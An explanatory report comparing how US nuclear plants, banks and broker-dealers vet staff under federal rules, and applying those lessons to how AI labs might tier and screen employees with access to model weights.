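# Vetting Staff Under Regulation: What Nuclear Power and Finance Offer AI Labs

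## Vetting by private employers under government rules

In regulated private vetting, an employer screens its own staff and decides whom to approve, while a government regulator sets the standard and inspects the employer's compliance. In the United States, nuclear power plants, banks and broker-dealers (firms that trade stocks, bonds and other securities) all work this way. A security clearance, by contrast, is a government decision, made after a government investigation, that a person may see classified information. Most reactor operators and stockbrokers never handle classified information, but they could still do a great deal of damage, so federal rules require their employers to vet them.

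Vetting here means the checks before a person starts, the decision to grant them access, and the monitoring afterwards. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a place, a system or information, including contractors. In *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*, Lyman (2013), who works on nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes two ways an insider can become a danger. Either a person with bad intentions gains access under false pretenses, or someone recruits a person who already has access. Checks before a person starts mainly address the first.

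AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also have insiders. The labs mostly stand to lose information, above all model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. As of December 2026, no comparable US statute appears to cover AI lab staff. A lab that vets its people sets its own standard, and no regulator inspects the result.

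### Who does what

A regulator, an employer and the FBI share the work, and the nuclear industry has the fullest version of this arrangement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the standard in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, which requires "high assurance" that people with access are trustworthy and reliable. The rule lists what an investigation must contain, from past employers to a psychological test. The licensee, the company that holds the federal license to run the plant, then investigates or hires a contractor to do part of the investigation. The FBI supplies the criminal record. Finally, one of the licensee's own employees, the reviewing official, weighs the file and grants, denies or withdraws unescorted access, which is permission to enter the plant's protected or vital areas without an escort. Only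 a licensee may grant this access, even when a contractor has collected some of the facts.

The NRC approves the plant's security plan, which includes the vetting program, and can look at the records, but it does not normally judge individual workers. The licensee must have the program audited about every 24 months by people independent of those who run it.

Securities firms usually submit new employees' fingerprints to the FBI through a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA oversees broker-dealers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* (2024) describes the process. FINRA forwards the prints to the FBI and returns any criminal history to the firm, which reviews it and makes the hiring decision. About 4,480 firms and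 other covered entities submit about 289,780 sets of prints a year.

Banks have less discretion. Section 19 of the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* bars anyone with a conviction for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering from working at an insured bank, unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) consents in writing. The bank must check for such convictions. *FDIC Approves Final Rule to Update Its Section 19 Regulations*, by the lawyers Shapiro and Norwillo (2024), describes this duty as a "reasonable, documented inquiry". The bank makes its own judgment in cases the bar doesn't cover.

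Inspection at nuclear plants is changing faster than the other parts. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved an overhaul that retires eight of eleven security inspection procedures, including the one on access authorization, and moves their most important elements into two new ones. According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), yearly baseline inspection hours would fall from 287 to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41 to 48 percent. Two months later, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed that licensees audit their vetting programs every 36 months instead of every 24, and that they stop repeating credit checks on existing staff. The NRC argued that security would hold up, partly because its own inspectors would still be watching. The April overhaul weakens that argument because it would cut inspection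 hours.

The proposal was still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) argues that the cuts have already gone too far and that the agency has given up nearly everything it gained after the 2001 attacks. Most of its evidence concerns mock assaults by armed teams, though, and none of it measures how well plants screen their workers.

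### How this differs from a security clearance

For a security clearance, the employer puts a name forward, and federal agencies investigate the person and decide under national rules such as Executive Order 12968 of August 1995. The NRC (1997) conformed its regulations on classified information to that order, among other requirements. The employer can decline to hire the person, but it cannot grant the clearance. At a nuclear plant, the employer largely handles the investigation and the decision itself.

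| | Security clearance | Nuclear plant | Bank | Broker-dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | A federal agency | The licensee or its contractor, with the FBI's record | The bank | The firm, with the FBI's record |
| Who decides | A federal agency | The licensee's reviewing official | The bank, but a covered conviction needs the FDIC's consent | The firm, unless the law disqualifies the person |
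| Who pays | Usually the government | The licensee | The bank | The firm |
| Who answers for the decision | The agency that made it | The licensee, to the NRC | The bank, to its regulators | The firm, to FINRA and the SEC |

A required check can cost the employer little if it is narrow. Fingerprinting checks only for a criminal record, and the SEC estimates that it takes half an hour of work per person at $310 an hour. That comes to $155 per person, or about $44.9 million a year across the industry.

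Accountability is stricter than the table suggests. A nuclear licensee remains responsible for the parts of the program that its contractors run. At a bank, anyone who knowingly breaks Section 19 faces a fine of up to $1,000,000 for each day of the violation, up to five years in prison, or both.

An employer with an empty post wants to fill it, which is a serious objection to letting that employer decide whether an applicant is safe. Moving the decision into government does not remove the pressure. The NRC gave way to it when vetting its own staff, shortly before it wrote the vetting rule for nuclear plants. *NRC's Security Clearance Program Can Be Strengthened* (1988), a report by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, found that the agency had routinely waived about 99 percent of its background investigation requirements for new hires. Clearances took too long, and the delay was hurting recruitment.

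The two systems also overlap. The NRC's 1991 guidance let plants skip fingerprinting for workers who already held an active government clearance, and the current rule requires a licensee to admit anyone the NRC has certified as suitable.

### Where the rules came from

Vetting rules came first to banking, where Congress enacted Section 19 in 1950 as a short prohibition with a penalty of $100 a day. For eighteen years, the FDIC's board judged applications for consent one at a time. In September 1968, the FDIC's chairman sent every insured bank a set of general guidelines, partly because government programs to hire and retrain the long-term unemployed were about to bring banks more applicants with criminal records. According to the FDIC (1998), acts of 1989 and 1990 "significantly expanded" the law. The 1989 act also introduced the criminal penalty.

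The SEC's fingerprinting rule grew out of the theft of large numbers of securities in the late 1960s, when ownership often depended on a paper certificate. Witnesses told a Senate subcommittee between 1971 and 1974 that organized crime was making good money from stolen securities and that firms had no easy way to identify risky employees. Congress responded in June 1975 with the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975*, and the SEC adopted the rule on March 16, 1976.

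Nuclear vetting began with a 1986 anti-terrorism law that required FBI checks. The industry then wrote most of the first full program itself. Its trade body published guidelines in August 1989, and the NRC accepted them as a way to comply with its 1991 access rule. The NRC's June 1991 guide, *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants*, made two exceptions. The industry had offered an appeal only to a licensee's permanent employees, and the NRC extended it to contractors and temporary staff. The industry had also wanted to exempt anyone who had held access at any point in the past year, but the NRC required at least 180 unbroken days of access.

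Lyman recalls that soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, two campaigners, Paul Leventhal and Dan Hirsch, wrote to the NRC's chairman to ask for better vetting of nuclear workers, along with anti-aircraft weapons and the National Guard. They got a noncommittal reply, but the NRC did act on vetting. According to its *Access Authorization Programs*, the agency issued advisories that autumn, then binding orders in February 2002 and January 2003. The second order dealt specifically with access authorization. The industry again wrote a manual for carrying it out, which the NRC endorsed in April 2004.

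The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned the orders into a permanent rule, with compliance due by March 31, 2010. It made licensees share information about workers with one another, expanded the duty to watch colleagues' behavior, and required fresh criminal and credit checks on everyone with unescorted access. It also extended vetting to people who could harm a plant through a computer without entering it. Some of the orders' requirements are not public because the NRC protects them as sensitive security information.

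### What each system was built to stop

The nuclear rule exists to prevent radiological sabotage, which the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) defines as a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger public health and safety through exposure to radiation. In finance, the FDIC's 1968 guidelines defined dishonesty as cheating or defrauding for gain, or wrongfully taking someone's property. Their stated purpose was stability and confidence in the banking system. When this screening fails, customers and firms lose money.

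AI labs also have reason to worry about sabotage and fraud, but their greatest fear is that an insider will copy the model weights or take research secrets that would help a rival build an equal model. Copying differs from the older threats in ways that matter for vetting. A saboteur has to tamper with the plant itself and get past guards, alarms and backup systems, and an embezzler leaves money missing from the accounts. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab may not discover the theft for months, if ever, and it cannot get the secret back. An insider may not even need a file to take a research idea, since a person can remember it.

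The securities thefts of the 1960s are the nearest precedent for the theft of model weights in one respect, because the securities were also portable and had an outside buyer waiting. But the 1975 act also required certain financial institutions to report missing and stolen securities and make inquiries about them, as the SEC explained in a release on the reporting rule. A certificate listed as stolen is hard to sell, whereas stolen weights run as well for the thief as for the lab, so protecting weights depends more on choosing and watching the people who can reach them.

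The nuclear rule covers remote workers if their duties let them take electronic actions that could harm a plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness. A similar test at an AI lab could miss a thief, who may need only permission to read.

### Two kinds of error

An employer vetting staff can make two errors: clearing a bad risk or rejecting a good person. Tightening the standard reduces the first error and increases the second. Because bad risks are rare, even a fairly accurate check can flag far more good people than bad risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employer screens 10,000 people, five of whom are bad risks, with a check that catches 80 percent of bad risks and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. The check catches four of the five bad risks and misses one. It also flags about 200 honest people, who make up roughly 98 percent of everyone flagged.

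The nuclear rule guards more against wrongly granting access than wrongly denying it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a reviewing official may not grant access until all the required information is in, but may deny it on disqualifying information before the file is complete. A worker who appeals remains without access during the appeal. The licensee must give a rejected person its reasons, accept further information and provide an impartial internal review, and applicants have the right to correct mistakes in the information investigators collected. These safeguards are especially important because other plants can see a denial, so one licensee's mistake can keep a person out of the whole industry until another licensee is willing to repeat the full process.

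Banking, by contrast, has recently loosened its rules. Section 19 used to cover many people with old or trivial offenses. Congress narrowed it in December 2022, and the FDIC's subsequent rule, *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024), implements exemptions for certain older offenses, for relatively minor ones, and for offenses committed at 21 or younger.

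## Deciding which jobs need vetting

The nuclear rule lists the kinds of people it covers. The securities rule covers everyone at the firm by default but lets the firm exempt people whose jobs keep them away from money and securities.

### Nuclear plants: covered if listed

The Code of Federal Regulations puts four groups under a plant's vetting program, known as access authorization:

- people with unescorted access
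- people whose duties let them affect safety, security or emergency preparedness electronically, on site or remotely
- people who carry out the plant's defense, such as armed officers and alarm station operators
- the reviewing officials themselves, and their counterparts at contractors

Anyone who will walk around a nuclear plant unescorted needs approval, whatever their rank or employer. A contractor's electrician who stays a month needs it just as the plant manager does. The licensee may also require approval for others, including contractors' employees.

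An occasional visitor can skip the vetting and go in with an escort. But if any licensee has denied someone access, that person must pass a new full review before going in with an escort or acting on important plant systems under supervision.

A corrupt vetter could let in an accomplice. The files are also sensitive, since a list of workers' debts, arrests and psychological problems would help anyone hoping to recruit one of them. The rule therefore also covers people who handle this information, including database managers and the psychologists who assess applicants. Outside screeners who only collect and process it can go through a shorter set of checks covering identity, local criminal records, credit, three years of employment, and reputation.

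Some jobs carry more power over the plant than others, and the rule sets stricter terms for them. This group includes:

- security managers, supervisors and instructors who know the plant's defensive strategy in detail
- people who can grant access to others
- people who search for weapons, explosives and other contraband
- network administrators and the IT staff who secure plant networks
- armed officers, alarm station operators and reactor operators, including operators who work mostly outside the control room

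The people on the list face more frequent rechecks, and a psychologist or psychiatrist must interview them even if their written test raises no concern. Few of them run the reactor. Most are listed because they could help someone else, for example by explaining how the guards would respond or by ignoring what is in a bag.

Even a trustworthy person may not need access to a particular area, so each licensee keeps a list of who may enter each vital area in normal conditions. The list may include only people with a continuing need for access, and the manager who directs a person's work must approve their inclusion. The licensee must update and re-approve the list at least every 31 days, so someone who changes jobs and no longer needs access should be removed within about a month, without anyone having to question their honesty.

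### Broker-dealers: covered unless exempt

SEC Rule 17f-2, *Fingerprinting of securities industry personnel*, requires a firm to fingerprint every partner, director, officer and employee unless an exemption applies. The main exemption covers a person who doesn't sell securities, doesn't regularly have access to the keeping, handling or processing of securities, money or the original records of either, and doesn't directly supervise anyone who does any of these things. FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About Fingerprint Processing* adds that being a foreign national or living abroad doesn't exempt a person.

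A firm that uses this exemption must keep a written notice. It names the exempt departments or positions, describes their duties in general terms, and explains the security measures that stop people without fingerprints on file from reaching money, securities and records. The firm keeps one copy at its main office and another wherever the exempt people work, and inspectors can ask to see it. The notice is useful because the firm must justify each gap in coverage in advance.

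If an employer creates a new kind of job and forgets to think about vetting, the securities rule still covers the person hired from the first day, and the firm is in breach if it does nothing. A rule that lists jobs may not cover that person until someone amends the list. The nuclear rule partly avoids this problem because it describes what people can do instead of giving job titles, and because plants have fences and gates that stop anyone who isn't on the list from entering alone. A broker-dealer has no equivalent barrier around its records, which may be scattered across offices and computer systems.

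Which jobs to vet also depends on the check's cost and its burden on the person. Covering everyone by default makes sense for a fingerprint check, where both are low. It makes much less sense for a psychological assessment, where an employer ought to be able to say why each job needs one.

### Fewer checks where less can go wrong

In March 2026 the NRC added a lighter vetting program for some new reactors. The program came with Part 53, an optional licensing framework that took effect on April 29, according to *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

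The eCFR's *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) sets a demanding qualifying test. The licensee must show that its plant has no "achievable" target sets, without counting on operators, alarms or armed guards. A target set is a combination of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause a dangerous release of radiation. It is achievable if the attackers in the design-basis threat (the attack that a plant must be able to withstand) could disable it, nobody could fix the situation in time, and the release would exceed set dose limits.

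Under the eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, a plant that passes still vets the same four groups, plus anyone with unescorted access to controlled areas where it uses or stores licensed material. But the rule requires no psychological assessment, sets no stricter terms for powerful jobs, and replaces the monthly vital-area list with a current list of approved people and a yearly review of each person's access. FBI rechecks can be ten years apart. The NRC's guidance for the new program is stricter on work history, however, and has licensees look into seven years of a new applicant's past jobs, while the older rule requires three.

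That guidance, the NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), describes the approach as "commensurate with risk and consequence to public health and safety". The NRC modeled it on existing programs for nonpower reactors and for companies that hold radioactive materials. The agency considers the full program adequate for any reactor technology, so its argument for the lighter one is that employers may check less where an insider can do less damage.

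The argument depends heavily on the analysis of what an insider could do. If the engineers have overlooked a way to cause a release, an insider who knows the plant is well placed to find it, and the licensee will have checked that person less thoroughly. The licensee is not allowed to count on guards or operators, which leaves some margin for error.

The NRC wants to match more of its requirements to the job. Its June 2026 proposal would lower the rate of random drug testing for most licensee employees, meaning those without critical safety or security functions. It would also let companies building reactors escort certain construction workers instead of enrolling them in a drug and alcohol program.

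### How firms missed thousands of people

Some of the largest securities firms missed thousands of people even though the vetting rules cover everyone by default. FINRA has fined several of these firms over "non-registered associated persons", who work for a firm or its affiliates, often in the back office, in jobs that don't require registration as a broker. The firms were supposed to fingerprint these people and screen them for statutory disqualification, a conviction, order or finding that by law bars someone from the securities business unless an exception is approved.

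Some firms screened staff against the wrong standard. FINRA found that from 2009 to 2017, J.P. Morgan Securities failed to properly screen about 8,600 people, or 95 percent of its non-registered staff. It didn't fingerprint about 2,000 of them in time. It fingerprinted others but compared the results only with the shorter list of crimes in federal banking law and a list of its own. Citigroup's broker-dealer made a similar mistake with many of the 10,400 people in its case, according to FINRA. FX News Group's *FINRA fines HSBC for screening failures* reported that HSBC did too, screening 2,191 people under Section 19, the banking law on convictions. A large financial group may employ bankers and brokers side by side, and it can mistake a check that satisfies one regulator for a complete one.

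Other firms failed to fingerprint people who worked abroad or for an affiliate. FINRA (2024) reported that Barclays didn't fingerprint 2,317 people in foreign locations and 1,663 in the United States. The bank's written procedures didn't require fingerprints from non-registered staff abroad and contained no method for deciding who was exempt. SG Americas, part of the French bank Société Générale, didn't fingerprint about 2,000 people employed by its affiliates, though FINRA (2025) said they had gone through other background checks.

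| Firm | People missed or poorly screened | Left before the firm could check them | Disqualified people found | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan Securities | About 8,600 | Not reported | 4 | $1.25 million |
| Citigroup | About 10,400 | Not reported | 3 | $1.25 million |
| HSBC | 2,191 | 304 | None among 1,837 checked | $650,000 |
| Barclays | 3,980 | 1,414 in the US, unknown abroad | Not reported | $1.25 million |
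| SG Americas | About 2,000 | 990 | None among those checked | $950,000 |

FINRA fined Goldman Sachs $1.25 million for failing to fingerprint at least 1,061 people on time between 2015 and 2018, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Goldman Sachs $1.25M for failing to fingerprint associated individuals*.

The firms found few disqualified people. J.P. Morgan and Citigroup together had seven among roughly 19,000, or about one in 2,700, although one had been at J.P. Morgan for ten years. FINRA did not accuse any of the seven of stealing. But the count is probably incomplete, because a firm can't fingerprint people who have already left. SG Americas never learned whether 990 former workers had disqualifying records. An employer that discovers a gap in its vetting late may be unable to find out how many disqualified people it employed.

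The rule may not cover everyone FINRA says it does. The text refers to partners, directors, officers and employees, and someone who works for an affiliate is not obviously any of these. In *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Fingerprinting Failures*, a commentary on the Barclays case, Barrentine thought regulators read "employees" to include people at affiliates who handle money, securities or original records. The SG Americas settlement seemed to go further and cover affiliates' staff regardless of what they handled. In *FINRA Fines Firms for Fingerprinting Failures*, Barrentine called this an expansive reading that FINRA had not explained. A rule based on access alone, as the nuclear one largely is, would avoid the argument about who counts as an employee.

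### Placing jobs at an AI lab

In a hypothetical AI lab with 3,000 staff, 600 have sensitive access, and 60 of those 600 could move model weights or change the security controls around them. This gives three tiers: the 60, the other 540 with sensitive access, and the 2,400 without it.

| Tier | People | What puts a job here | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2,400 | No access to research secrets or unreleased models | Sales, payroll, most office staff |
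| Sensitive | 540 | Can learn research secrets or use unreleased models, but can't take the weights out | Researchers, training engineers, an assistant who reads a research director's email |
| Critical | 60 | Can move weights, change security controls or give someone else the power to do so | Storage administrators, security engineers, people who approve access, vetting staff |

The lab should sort jobs by what each person's accounts allow, since job titles and organization charts can mislead. For every account, it needs to know what the holder can read, copy and change, and whether the holder could get more permissions without anyone else's approval. An administrator of the login system may not be permitted to open the weights but could create an account that is, which puts the job in the critical tier.

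Putting all 3,000 people in the critical tier would wrongly flag too many of them. A check that wrongly flags 2 percent of honest people would flag about 60 people if applied to the whole staff, but only about one if applied to the 60 people in the critical tier. The 540 people in the sensitive tier still need real vetting because they know the research secrets.

The lab could use both kinds of coverage rule, one for each tier. Anyone whose account can reach the research network would be in the sensitive tier unless the security team recorded a reason to exempt them, much as Rule 17f-2 requires. The critical tier would be a list that gives a reason for each job, and a manager would renew the approvals every month, which is a small task with 60 names. Permissions that expire unless a manager renews them would work better than a reminder to review the list.

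A lab can also move a job down a tier by changing what the job allows. The lighter nuclear program offers a good test, which is to judge what a person in the job could do without counting on guards to stop them. A researcher who uses a model through an interface that never releases the weights may belong in the sensitive tier. A researcher who could copy the weights belongs in the critical tier, even if the security team watches their downloads.

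Cloud contractors are easy to miss, because many labs run their models in another company's data centers. That company's administrators may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights, but they aren't among the lab's 3,000 staff. A lab could ask in its contract for the final say on access, as a nuclear licensee has over its contractors' workers, although a large cloud provider may refuse to let a customer approve its staff. If the provider refuses, the lab would need technical controls that stop the provider's administrators from reading the weights, or it would have to accept that it can't vet everyone with critical access.

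AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, create a similar gap inside the lab. An engineer who can't open the weights directly may be able to instruct an agent that can. For vetting purposes, that engineer has the agent's access as well as their own, as does anyone who can rewrite the agent's standing instructions or widen its permissions. If 200 engineers in the sensitive tier can direct an agent with administrator rights, the lab has 260 people in its critical tier and has vetted only 60 of them to that level. It could vet the other 200 more strictly, but limiting each agent to the permissions of the person directing it would be cheaper and would keep the tier at 60.

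## Fingerprint checks and disqualifying convictions

Once an employer has listed the jobs that need vetting, the first check is usually for a criminal record. The FBI can run the best search in the United States, because it uses fingerprints and covers every state, but most private employers have no right to ask for one.

### Why an employer needs a law to see FBI records

States create most criminal records. Police report arrests to a state repository, prosecutors and courts report how the cases ended, and the FBI links the repositories so that one search covers the country. According to GAO's *Criminal History Records* (2015), the FBI system handled about 120 million searches for hiring, licensing and similar purposes in fiscal years 2009 through 2013.

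The FBI shares these records outside law enforcement only where a law authorizes it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exchange of FBI identification records* cites the laws that cover banks, parts of the securities industry, futures associations and nuclear power plants. States can also pass licensing laws that give government officials access to the records, and those officials then decide whether a person may work.

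Two of the federal laws require employers to run the check. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act (*Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks* in the U.S. Code) directs the NRC to require licensees to fingerprint people before giving them unescorted access to a plant or access to safeguards information, which includes protected details of plant security. Section 17(f)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act puts a similar duty on broker-dealers.

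Banks get FBI records under a looser law. A 1972 spending act, now in the U.S. Code's *Funds for exchange of identification records*, lets the FBI use its budget to share records with officials of federally chartered or insured banks to "promote or maintain the security" of those banks. The act doesn't require banks to request the records. Section 19 requires banks to look for convictions, but their inquiry doesn't have to include fingerprints.

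The 1972 act mentions only banks, but the FBI has read it broadly. The FBI's *Checks on Employees of Banks and Related Entities* allows checks on staff of a bank's subsidiaries, holding companies and contractors if they are closely involved in running the bank or have access to its restricted areas, infrastructure or assets. A bank can therefore check an outside technician who maintains its computers.

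Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer that obtains an applicant's FBI record may use it only for the purpose it gave and may not pass it to outsiders. The employer must tell applicants that it will use their fingerprints to search FBI records, and it must let them correct or complete any record the search returns. It should give them a reasonable time to do so before turning anyone down because of the record.

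*The Attorney General's Report on Criminal History Background Checks 2006* (Department of Justice) recommended giving more private employers access to criminal history records. According to GAO, a separate task force proposed limiting any expansion to jobs involving vulnerable people or sensitive information, plus others the Attorney General considered necessary for public safety or national security. The regulation's list of industries still dates from 1999 and doesn't include AI labs.

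### How a set of prints travels

Most employers don't deal with the FBI directly. A brokerage firm uses a channeler, a contractor the FBI has approved to submit fingerprints and return the results to employers legally entitled to see them. FINRA used to do this job itself. The SEC's *Declaration of Effectiveness of the Fingerprint Plan* (2021) explains that the vendor of FINRA's aging software stopped supporting it in July 2021, and FINRA decided to hand the work to an outside company. That company, First Advantage Biometrics, has 650 collection sites in the United States, according to FINRA's *Fingerprint Program for Transfer Agents and Clearing Agencies*.

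The firm first gives the applicant a written privacy notice and obtains written consent. A technician scans the applicant's fingers at a collection site or at the firm's office. The channeler checks the quality of the images and sends them to the FBI, which typically answers within 48 hours, according to FINRA. The firm can then read the result in the Central Registration Depository (CRD), the securities industry's shared record of brokers and their history.

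FINRA, like the firm, reviews the fingerprint results. It compares any criminal history with the applicant's answers on Form U4, the filing that registers a broker with a firm, and looks for disqualifying convictions. It can therefore catch a conviction that the firm misses or ignores.

The prints must arrive within 30 days of the Form U4. If they don't, FINRA makes the broker's registration inactive, and the broker has to stop doing business until the FBI has processed the prints.

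A nuclear licensee sends fingerprints to the NRC, which checks the paperwork, forwards the prints to the FBI and returns everything the FBI sends back. Banks have long sent theirs through their trade association. American Banker's *ABA Offering Electronic Fingerprint Relay System* reported that the FBI made the American Bankers Association the channeling agent for banks in 1982, and that electronic submission later cut the wait from as much as two months to four to six days. About 10 percent of the prints revealed a criminal record. That figure is old, but it gives some idea of how many records an employer has to interpret, most of which may have no bearing on the job.

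The fee is small. From October 1, 2026, the FBI (2026) charges $15 for a set of prints, up from $12, or $13 for centralized billing providers. Brokerage firms pay the $13 rate, plus whatever the company that collects the prints charges. The NRC's *Licensee Criminal History Records Checks & Firearms Background Check Information*, last updated in June 2025, lists a fee of $32 per person. When the NRC (2024) set that fee, $11.25 of it went to the FBI and the rest covered the NRC's own costs. The FBI's share has risen since, so the total may have to rise too.

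Some people don't have readable fingerprints, often because the ridges have worn down. A brokerage firm has to submit their prints three times. If the FBI rejects all three sets as illegible, the person is exempt from the fingerprinting requirement, and since 1982 the firm hasn't needed to apply to the SEC for that exemption, according to *Notice To Members 83-3* from NASD, FINRA's predecessor. In some of these cases FINRA can ask the FBI to search by name instead, which is a weaker check.

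Staff abroad are harder to fingerprint. The FBI requires ink prints on a paper card for anyone printed outside the United States, and the firm has to mail the card to FINRA. Some countries restrict the fingerprinting of employees, and a firm with staff there can ask the SEC for an exemption.

Employers may eventually be able to fingerprint people less often. The FBI's *Reuse of Noncriminal Justice Fingerprints for Noncriminal Justice Purposes Policy* (2026) would let an approved employer resubmit prints under a different law if the law lets the employer keep them, the applicant starts the request, and a biometric check first confirms the applicant's identity. An older policy allowed reuse only for the original purpose. In August 2026, FINRA was still waiting for the FBI to explain how approval would work, and it told firms to keep taking new prints.

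Reuse would help a financial group whose staff move between its bank and its brokerage, but it wouldn't prevent a mistake like J.P. Morgan's, which was to compare the results with the wrong list of crimes.

### What the record leaves out

An employer without access to FBI records can hire a commercial screening company. These companies generally lack that access too, so they collect information from courts, states and other sources and match it to the applicant by name, date of birth and similar details. Goggins and DeBacco (2024), in *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, explain that such matches are unreliable because different people can have the same name and age, and documents can be forged. An applicant with a common name may be matched to a stranger's conviction. The company may also miss an applicant's conviction because it is under a former name or in a county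 the company didn't search.

GAO reported that federal regulators had settled complaints against screening companies, including cases where a company sent an employer the wrong person's records. Some states also don't let these companies search state records. But commercial checks can be faster, and a search of court files may show how a case ended when the FBI's record doesn't.

Fingerprints largely solve the problem of identifying a person, but that person's criminal record can be incomplete. A complete record shows both the arrest and the disposition, meaning how the case ended. In 2012, 20 states told federal surveyors that more than 75 percent of their arrest records had dispositions, up from 16 states in 2006. Ten states said that half or fewer did.

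These figures are old, and people often misread a related one. The Attorney General's 2006 report stated that only half of the arrest records in the FBI's national index had dispositions. FBI officials told GAO that the figure reflected a misunderstanding of the system, because some states keep the dispositions themselves and the FBI retrieves them when someone runs a search. An employer may therefore receive a fuller record than the FBI holds. By October 2023, 26 states had joined a program to answer such requests from their own files, according to Goggins and DeBacco. For the other states, the FBI still relies partly on its own copies, which are generally less complete.

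A disposition can go missing because a prosecutor drops a case and doesn't tell the state repository, or because the case number changes as the file moves from the police to the court. Sometimes the police issue a citation and release the person without creating an official arrest record. FBI audits between 2011 and 2013 found 12 of 44 states out of compliance with rules on keeping complete records or submitting them promptly. One state submitted its dispositions only twice a year.

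Missing dispositions delay applicants' checks. Officials in one state told GAO that a check took a day or two if it found nothing or found a complete record, but up to several months if someone had to find out how a case had ended. In Washington State, the applicant has to get the missing papers from the court. An employer in a hurry may hire someone else in the meantime, so a person whose charges were dropped years ago can lose a job without anyone deciding that they were a risk.

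Foreign convictions are a larger gap. The FBI's system contains records from every state but from only some foreign agencies, so a check on someone who has always lived abroad will probably find nothing, whatever they have done. This makes some of the fingerprinting that FINRA enforces look like a formality. If Barclays had fingerprinted its foreign staff on time, it would have obeyed the rule, but most of them were unlikely to appear in the FBI's records. An employer would often learn more from a certificate issued by the police where the person lives.

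Criminal records also exclude intelligence and investigative information, and most exclude juvenile cases. If the FBI is investigating an applicant but hasn't arrested them, the fingerprint check won't reveal it.

### What disqualifies a person in finance

The Securities Exchange Act bars a person from working for a broker-dealer, unless FINRA or the SEC allows an exception, if the person has any of the following:

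- a felony conviction of any kind in the past ten years
- a conviction in the past ten years for certain misdemeanors, mainly ones involving securities, theft of money, forgery, bribery or false statements
- a court injunction against unlawful investment activity, however old
- a bar or a current suspension imposed by the SEC, FINRA or a similar body
- a final order from a state regulator or federal banking agency that bars the person from the business or rests on a law against fraud
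- a finding that the person willfully broke federal securities law, failed to supervise someone who broke it, or lied to a regulator in an application

Of these grounds for statutory disqualification, only the first two are convictions, so a fingerprint check can't be expected to find the rest. Firms and FINRA look for those in CRD and in regulators' own records.

The ten years run from the conviction, which has odd results. Someone who serves nine years in prison immediately after conviction becomes eligible a year after release, while someone who got probation for a minor felony waits the full ten years in the community. The type of felony makes no difference either, so a felony drunk-driving conviction counts as much as one for fraud.

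Section 19 covers only crimes involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering, so a bank may hire someone recently convicted of assault without asking the FDIC. But it also applies to people who were never convicted if they entered a pretrial diversion program, in which a prosecutor agrees to drop a case once the defendant meets certain conditions.

Before December 2022, the bar for most covered offenses never expired, although the FDIC exempted some minor ones. The Fair Hiring in Banking Act added time limits:

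| Offense | When the bar ends |
|---|---|
| Most covered offenses | Seven years after the offense, or five years after release from prison |
| Offenses committed at 21 or younger | 30 months after sentencing |
| Misdemeanors involving dishonesty | One year after the offense, not counting time in custody |
| Shoplifting, trespass, fare evasion, use of a fake ID | One year after the conviction or entry into a diversion program |
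| Certain federal crimes, such as bank fraud and embezzlement by bank staff | Only if the FDIC consents |

For the federal crimes in the last row, the FDIC can't consent in the first ten years unless the court that sentenced the person approves. Under the act, the bar also doesn't apply to drug possession or to records that a court has expunged or sealed. The FDIC's rule, which took effect in October 2024, gives more detail. For example, it counts the seven years from the last date of the misconduct, so if a person stole from an employer over several years, the period begins with the final theft.

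### How a barred person can get permission

A disqualified person can apply to FINRA only through a brokerage firm, which has to sponsor the application and explain what job the person would do, who would supervise them and how closely. FINRA considers how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened, what the person has done since, and whether the firm has a good enough record to be trusted with the supervision. If FINRA's staff oppose the application, the case can go to a hearing and then to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and the SEC can review the outcome. A new hire can't start until FINRA approves the application. Someone who becomes disqualified while already employed can generally keep working under extra supervision until FINRA decides.

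The need for a sponsor is a serious obstacle, because a firm must want the person enough to wait, do the paperwork and accept closer scrutiny. Firms are more likely to do this for a broker with many clients than for a clerk.

For a bank job, either the person or the bank can apply to the FDIC for consent, so a person can apply before looking for a job and doesn't have to persuade an employer to wait. Since the 2022 act, the FDIC has had to assess each application individually, considering evidence of rehabilitation, the person's age at the time, how long ago the offense happened and how it relates to the job. It must rely mainly on the FBI's record and let the applicant check that record for mistakes.

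Both systems therefore include some judgment. The law decides who is barred, and an outside body decides who gets an exception.

### How a nuclear plant reads the same record

No conviction automatically keeps a person out of a nuclear plant. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the reviewing official to evaluate the applicant's entire criminal history and decide whether it reflects badly on their trustworthiness and reliability. The official weighs that history with everything else in the file, such as past employers' accounts and the psychological assessment.

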